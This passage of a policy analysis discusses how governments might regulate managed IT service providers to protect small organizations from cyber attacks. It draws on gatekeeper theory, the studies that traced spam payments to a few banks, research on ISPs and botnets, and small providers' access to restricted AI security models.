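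The Federation of Small Businesses, a British lobby group, complained in 2016 that small firms carried an unfair share of the cost of cyber crime. A duty on providers would take some of the work off small firms, but they might still have to pay for it.

### Would duties make concentration worse?

Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue from small providers. The outside assessment used in American defence contracts costs about $35,000 a year, which would be 1.8% of revenue for the provider with 80 customers and 0.02% for a firm 100 times its size. Some owners would sell their businesses rather than pay. If five providers with 80 customers each merged, one stolen login might open the systems of 400 organizations instead of 80.

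Exempting small providers avoids this pressure but leaves their customers without the law's protection. A better answer is to regulate how far one compromise can spread. If the merged firm had to ensure that no login could open more than 20 customers' systems, someone who stole one would reach fewer organizations than at any of the original five firms. That rule would not help against a flaw in the management software, and an official list of approved tools could add to that danger by steering providers towards the same few products. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on which duties a government chooses, and it is most likely to be false if those duties are costly and general.

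### Kraakman's conditions

In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman studied a more general form of this problem, asking when the law should penalize people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor mainly profit from it. Accountants whose clients commit fraud are a standard example. Kraakman used "gatekeeper" to mean someone who prevents misconduct by refusing cooperation that the wrongdoer needs.

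He set four conditions for this to work:

- Practicable penalties do not deter serious misconduct by the wrongdoers themselves.
- Intermediaries lack sufficient private incentives to prevent it.
- Intermediaries can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce intermediaries to detect it at reasonable cost.

Attacks on small organizations easily meet the condition about deterrence, because many attackers work from countries that will not extradite them, and the long sentence for one of the Kaseya attackers did not stop later campaigns. Providers also have too little private incentive to prevent these attacks, because they usually bear only a small part of their customers' losses.

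It is less certain that providers can reliably prevent attacks. An accountant can block a fraudulent company by refusing to sign, but an attacker doesn't need a provider's approval. The provider can only make itself and its customers harder to break into. Those customers are safer, but attackers can move on to more careless firms, so the total number of attacks may fall by less than it would appear from the provider's own record. The cost of detection varies with the problem. A firm with 12 staff can detect an old software version cheaply, but detecting an intruder at 3 a.m. usually means paying a specialist.

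Kraakman's conditions matter most when the law would hold a provider responsible for attacks it did nothing to enable, such as a false invoice sent straight to the customer's bookkeeper. The case for responsibility is simpler when an intruder uses the provider's own administrator login, because the provider created that danger by holding the access. A government could reasonably impose strict duties on providers to protect their own access and much lighter duties for the rest of the customer's security.

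### Cutting off payments to spammers

The best precedent for stopping online crime through intermediaries comes from spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for where the sellers behind spam had the fewest alternatives. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from spam and picked out those advertising drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They traced the companies that registered and hosted the websites. They then bought goods with prepaid Visa cards and used the card issuer's records to identify the bank that received each payment.

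The researchers obtained records for 76 purchases, which went through only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the advertised goods, measured by the volume of spam. This assumes that each seller used the same bank for all its websites, which the purchases almost always confirmed. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the website names, but a seller could buy a new name for under a dollar. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, so banks were the better place to intervene.

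Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain payments to the banks the researchers had identified. In practice, brand owners used the card networks' own rules. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that Visa's and MasterCard's contracts with banks prohibit sales of goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. A brand owner could make a test purchase and complain, and the card network would warn the seller's bank that it might face a fine.

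In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) compared merchant accounts that had drawn complaints with accounts that had not, and checked what each sales network did after an account went out of use. Across this study and their earlier one, they attempted 676 orders from 40 networks over two years, and 429 went through.

| The network's next payment | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
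|---|---|---|
| Went to the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, and a seller who left could lose more than $1 million that the bank had held back. But the share of accounts with no further successful purchase was almost the same whether or not they had drawn complaints. The difference was larger for pirated software, at 38% with complaints and 18% without, though only 16 software accounts had drawn complaints. The sellers' own messages are stronger evidence. One software maker had complained about every new account it could find, and in late 2011 a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that all the networks selling pirated software had closed.

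Drug sellers faced less thorough pressure, and many survived by adapting. Some demanded identity documents to keep out investigators, and one marketer complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Others disguised their business, and the share of drug payments with the wrong category code rose from about 10% at the start of the study to close to 70% in its last two months. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* later described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. Pressure on an intermediary worked best when it was sustained and covered the whole market.

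### Internet providers and infected computers

Governments have also tried to clean up infected home and office computers through internet service providers. Criminals control such computers remotely in networks called botnets. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) used the sources of spam as a rough guide to where the infected machines were, because botnets sent most of the world's spam at the time. Its data came from a spam trap, a set of email addresses never used for real messages. Between 2005 and 2008, the trap received 63 billion messages or connection attempts from about 138 million internet addresses.

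There were at least 4,000 internet providers in the world, but 50 of them accounted for over half of these addresses, and ten accounted for about 30%. Providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in how many of these addresses they had, and the gap could be more than tenfold even within one country. Larger providers did slightly better per customer than smaller ones, contrary to what many people in the industry believed.

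These differences suggest that internet providers had a lot of freedom to do better, and that sharing a country's laws did not make them perform alike. The direct evidence that government action helps is thin. Internet providers in countries that had joined the London Action Plan, an international agreement against spam, had 12% fewer infections in a simple comparison. In one of the fuller statistical models, membership appeared to be associated with more infections unless the model also accounted for education and software piracy. Internet Governance Project's *New OECD Study on Role of ISPs in Fighting Infected Machines* (2010) says government efforts "seem to help", and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

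Voluntary promises were also hard to judge. Dutch internet providers with over 90% of the market had signed an agreement to deal with infected customers, but nobody had figures on how many of those customers they contacted. In earlier research, van Eeten and Bauer found that one large company with more than four million customers contacted about 1,000 a month. Even if only 1% of its customers had infected machines, it was contacting only about one in 40 of them a month.

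### How IT providers differ

| | Banks used by spam sellers | Internet providers | Managed service providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated | Three handled over 95% of the goods | 50 had over half of the infected addresses | Nearly 13,000 in Britain alone |
| Who commits the crime | The bank's own customer | A criminal using the customer's computer | A criminal attacking the provider or customer |
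| What the firm can do | Close the account | Warn customers or cut them off | Change almost anything on customers' systems |
| How outsiders can check | Test purchases | Spam traps | Internet scans, which show only part |

Managed service providers can fix far more problems than the firms in either precedent could. An internet provider could tell the dental practice that it had an infected computer, but the practice's IT provider can repair it. Customers of managed service providers also want the protection, or at least have no reason to evade it the way spam sellers evaded the card networks. This avoids much of the concern in *Revenue Chokepoints* that payment companies might punish lawful websites.

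But the precedents worked with a few dozen firms at most, and there is no comparably small group among managed service providers. Their tool vendors are a closer match, since five vendors have about 75% of the market for management software. A government that followed the spam study's model would start with the vendors.

Outsiders could also measure banks and internet providers without their help, but no equivalent test shows how well a managed service provider separates its administrator accounts. If regulators published the results of internet scans, as researchers did with spam, customers could at least see which providers left old servers exposed. A careful regulator would first give providers time to fix the problem.

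### Comparing the instruments

| Instrument | Effect on a provider with 12 staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Officials know whom to call in an emergency | Careless firms can register too |
| Minimum security | It must take certain precautions | Paperwork, and pressure to merge |
| Duty to notify customers | It must admit to an intrusion | Warnings often arrive after the damage |
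| Liability | It pays more when customers lose money | It may have too little money to pay |
| Subsidy | It can afford monitoring or training | Pays some firms for what they already do |
| Certification | It can prove its quality to buyers | Lenient inspectors |
| Early access to AI models | It may find or investigate threats sooner | Few small firms have the skills to use it |

Registration is the easiest policy to defend, because it gives officials a list of firms to call in an emergency, as Louisiana's register does for providers that serve public bodies. The National Society of IT Service Providers, an American trade body founded in 2021, would rather have the industry set professional standards than legislators. A voluntary society can raise standards among its members, but the firms that officials most need to reach are unlikely to join.

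Minimum security rules would do more if they required providers of every size to follow a short list of precautions for their own access. The UK government has chosen broader duties for fewer firms, and MPs have questioned both the size threshold and the broad definition of a managed service. A short list would partly address both concerns, because a small firm could follow it without a compliance department.

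Requiring providers to notify customers of an intrusion is useful even when the warning comes late, because customers cannot look for an intruder they don't know about. Notification takes little work if the provider can send every customer the same short message. Business groups worry about the paperwork, and the US Chamber of Commerce objected in 2024 that CISA's proposed reporting rules for critical infrastructure covered too many firms and incidents. That objection applies more to long reports for the government than to a phone call to a customer such as a dental practice.

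Researchers disagree about liability. Van Eeten and colleagues recount that Anderson and co-authors proposed in 2008 to make internet providers, not consumers, liable for infected machines, with fixed damages for providers that were slow to act. Other legal scholars doubted that victims could prove their cases. Fixed damages could suit managed service providers in narrow cases where proof is easy. For example, a provider might owe each customer $100 for each week it left a critical flaw unfixed after an official deadline. With 80 customers, that is $8,000 a week, enough to get the owner's attention without closing the firm. Unlimited liability would add little for a firm that small unless the law also required insurance.

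As part of its campaign against botnets, Germany subsidized a call centre to which internet providers could send customers who needed help cleaning their computers. For small IT providers, the most useful subsidy might be for monitoring at night. If the roughly 9,400 British providers that the UK bill exempts each looked after 800 users, which is a guess, and monitoring cost $5 per user per month, subsidizing half of that would cost about $226 million a year. Some of the money would go to firms that already buy monitoring, so a government should try this in one region before paying for it everywhere.

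Certification would help customers judge quality if the certifier is honest. *Intermediaries Revisited*, a paper on certification markets, notes that critics have repeatedly accused even the most established certifiers of laxity, self-dealing and collusion. Credit rating agencies failed badly before the 2008 financial crisis even though they had reputations to protect. A government could reduce the problem by assigning inspectors to providers at random instead of letting each provider choose its own.

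Some rules go further and require a firm to police the companies it deals with. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* argues that this gives regulators with few resources a promising tool but can also create unaccountable authority. If the law held a provider responsible for its customers' security, the provider might refuse to serve a practice that declined an expensive and unnecessary product. Any law that imposes such a duty should therefore specify which precautions a provider may insist on.

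### Access to restricted AI models

AI companies now restrict access to some models that are especially good at finding and exploiting software flaws. If providers could use these models before attackers had anything similar, they might find weaknesses first. Small providers can apply to some of the programmes that grant access, but AI companies have mostly favoured much larger partners.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the company added about 150 organizations in June and estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a provider with 80 customers would affect far fewer. Anthropic also planned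 to enlarge its Cyber Verification Program to give many more organizations similar capabilities for specific defensive tasks. By November, organizations in cybersecurity could apply for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A small security provider could therefore apply, but a general IT provider might struggle to show that it works in cybersecurity.

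OpenAI has said more about intermediaries. It argues against confining powerful models to a few selected organizations. In its April 2026 plan, it acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run such models themselves, and it intends to reach them through managed security service providers, among others. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that the company was extending access the same month to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

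OpenAI has since set up a partner programme called Daybreak, which includes a route for managed services in which the partner's trained staff use the model and the customer receives the results. The 20 listed partners include Cisco, IBM, Sophos and Zscaler but no small IT provider, and OpenAI warns that applying does not guarantee access. A technician at a small provider could also try the *Request Daybreak Access* form for vetted enterprise customers and cybersecurity practitioners, who must supply extra identification and explain their work. OpenAI's separate government tier has stricter terms that forbid approved users to resell their access or build it into services for customers, so a provider could not use a town council's access to protect the dental practice.

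Small providers may not lose much by waiting. They rarely write software, so a model that searches code for flaws is more useful to the vendors whose products they run. If a vendor had used one to search N-central before Sean Bales published the 33 flaws he had found in it, providers might have received the fixes without the emergency. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. For the 12-person provider, that means more updates to install, and installing them requires technicians' time and ordinary tools more than a restricted model. The provider can also benefit from such a model indirectly, by buying monitoring from a partner such as Sophos.

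Security providers have more to gain. A commentator at the British firm Red Helix told IT Channel Oxygen that Mythos was a chance to improve detection and response, and that firms which build AI into their monitoring would quickly pull ahead. If that is right, giving early access only to large firms could push customers towards them and increase concentration. But if access is wide, an intruder who took over a provider's account could gain a powerful hacking model as well as access to the systems of 80 organizations. AI companies should at least require separate administrator accounts before they approve a provider.

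Providers can also lose access to a model. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models did not return until 1 July. A provider that uses a restricted model should be able to protect its customers without it for a few weeks.

### Vendors, platforms, insurers and free services

Some small organizations would gain more from action elsewhere.

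| Small organization | What may help more than its own provider | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Dental practice with a careless provider | Secure defaults from the provider's tool vendor | Tested backups |
| Self-employed plumber with a phone and online email | Secure defaults from the cloud platform | Help after a fraud |
| Engineering firm with 45 staff, one of them in IT | An insurer's conditions | Cover at night |
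| Charity with five staff and no IT budget | Free public services | Regular upkeep |

Secure defaults from tool vendors help most when a customer's provider is careless or overworked. The RMM+ add-on would have been far less dangerous if it had required the provider to set a key before it would run. Governments have mostly relied on persuading vendors. In 2024 CISA launched a pledge for software makers to work on goals such as wider two-step verification and fewer default passwords, and in 2025 Britain published a voluntary code of practice for software vendors. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make secure design compulsory, so it should offer a useful comparison with the voluntary schemes.

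Cloud platforms suit organizations that have no server and do nearly all their work in email and shared documents. Since 2019, Microsoft has turned on basic protections, including two-step verification, for new tenants. In 2022 it reported that organizations with these defaults had 80% less account compromise than its customers as a whole. Those organizations may have differed from other customers in other ways, but the setting costs almost nothing and reaches firms that have never heard of a managed service provider. Two-step verification can still lock out a volunteer who loses a phone, and someone has to help them back in.

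An insurer has the most influence over a firm that needs cover, has no provider to ask and employs somebody who can carry out the insurer's conditions. It has much less influence over a charity that buys no insurance. Some providers now sell insurance with their security services. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *The New MSP*, a webinar for providers, presented insurance as an optional part of a security service, with eligibility depending partly on the customer's security. This could reward good security, but a provider that earns money from the policy has a reason to overstate the quality of its own work, so the insurer should check that work itself.

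Free public services make the most sense for organizations that cannot pay anyone. Britain's NCSC offers a free service that warns organizations about signs of an attack on their networks, and CISA scans the internet-facing systems of American public bodies and critical infrastructure for free. But a warning does little for a charity with nobody who can act on it, and few small firms look for such help. Germany's call centre dealt with the second problem by having internet providers send people to it, and banks could do the same for a treasurer who has just paid a false invoice.
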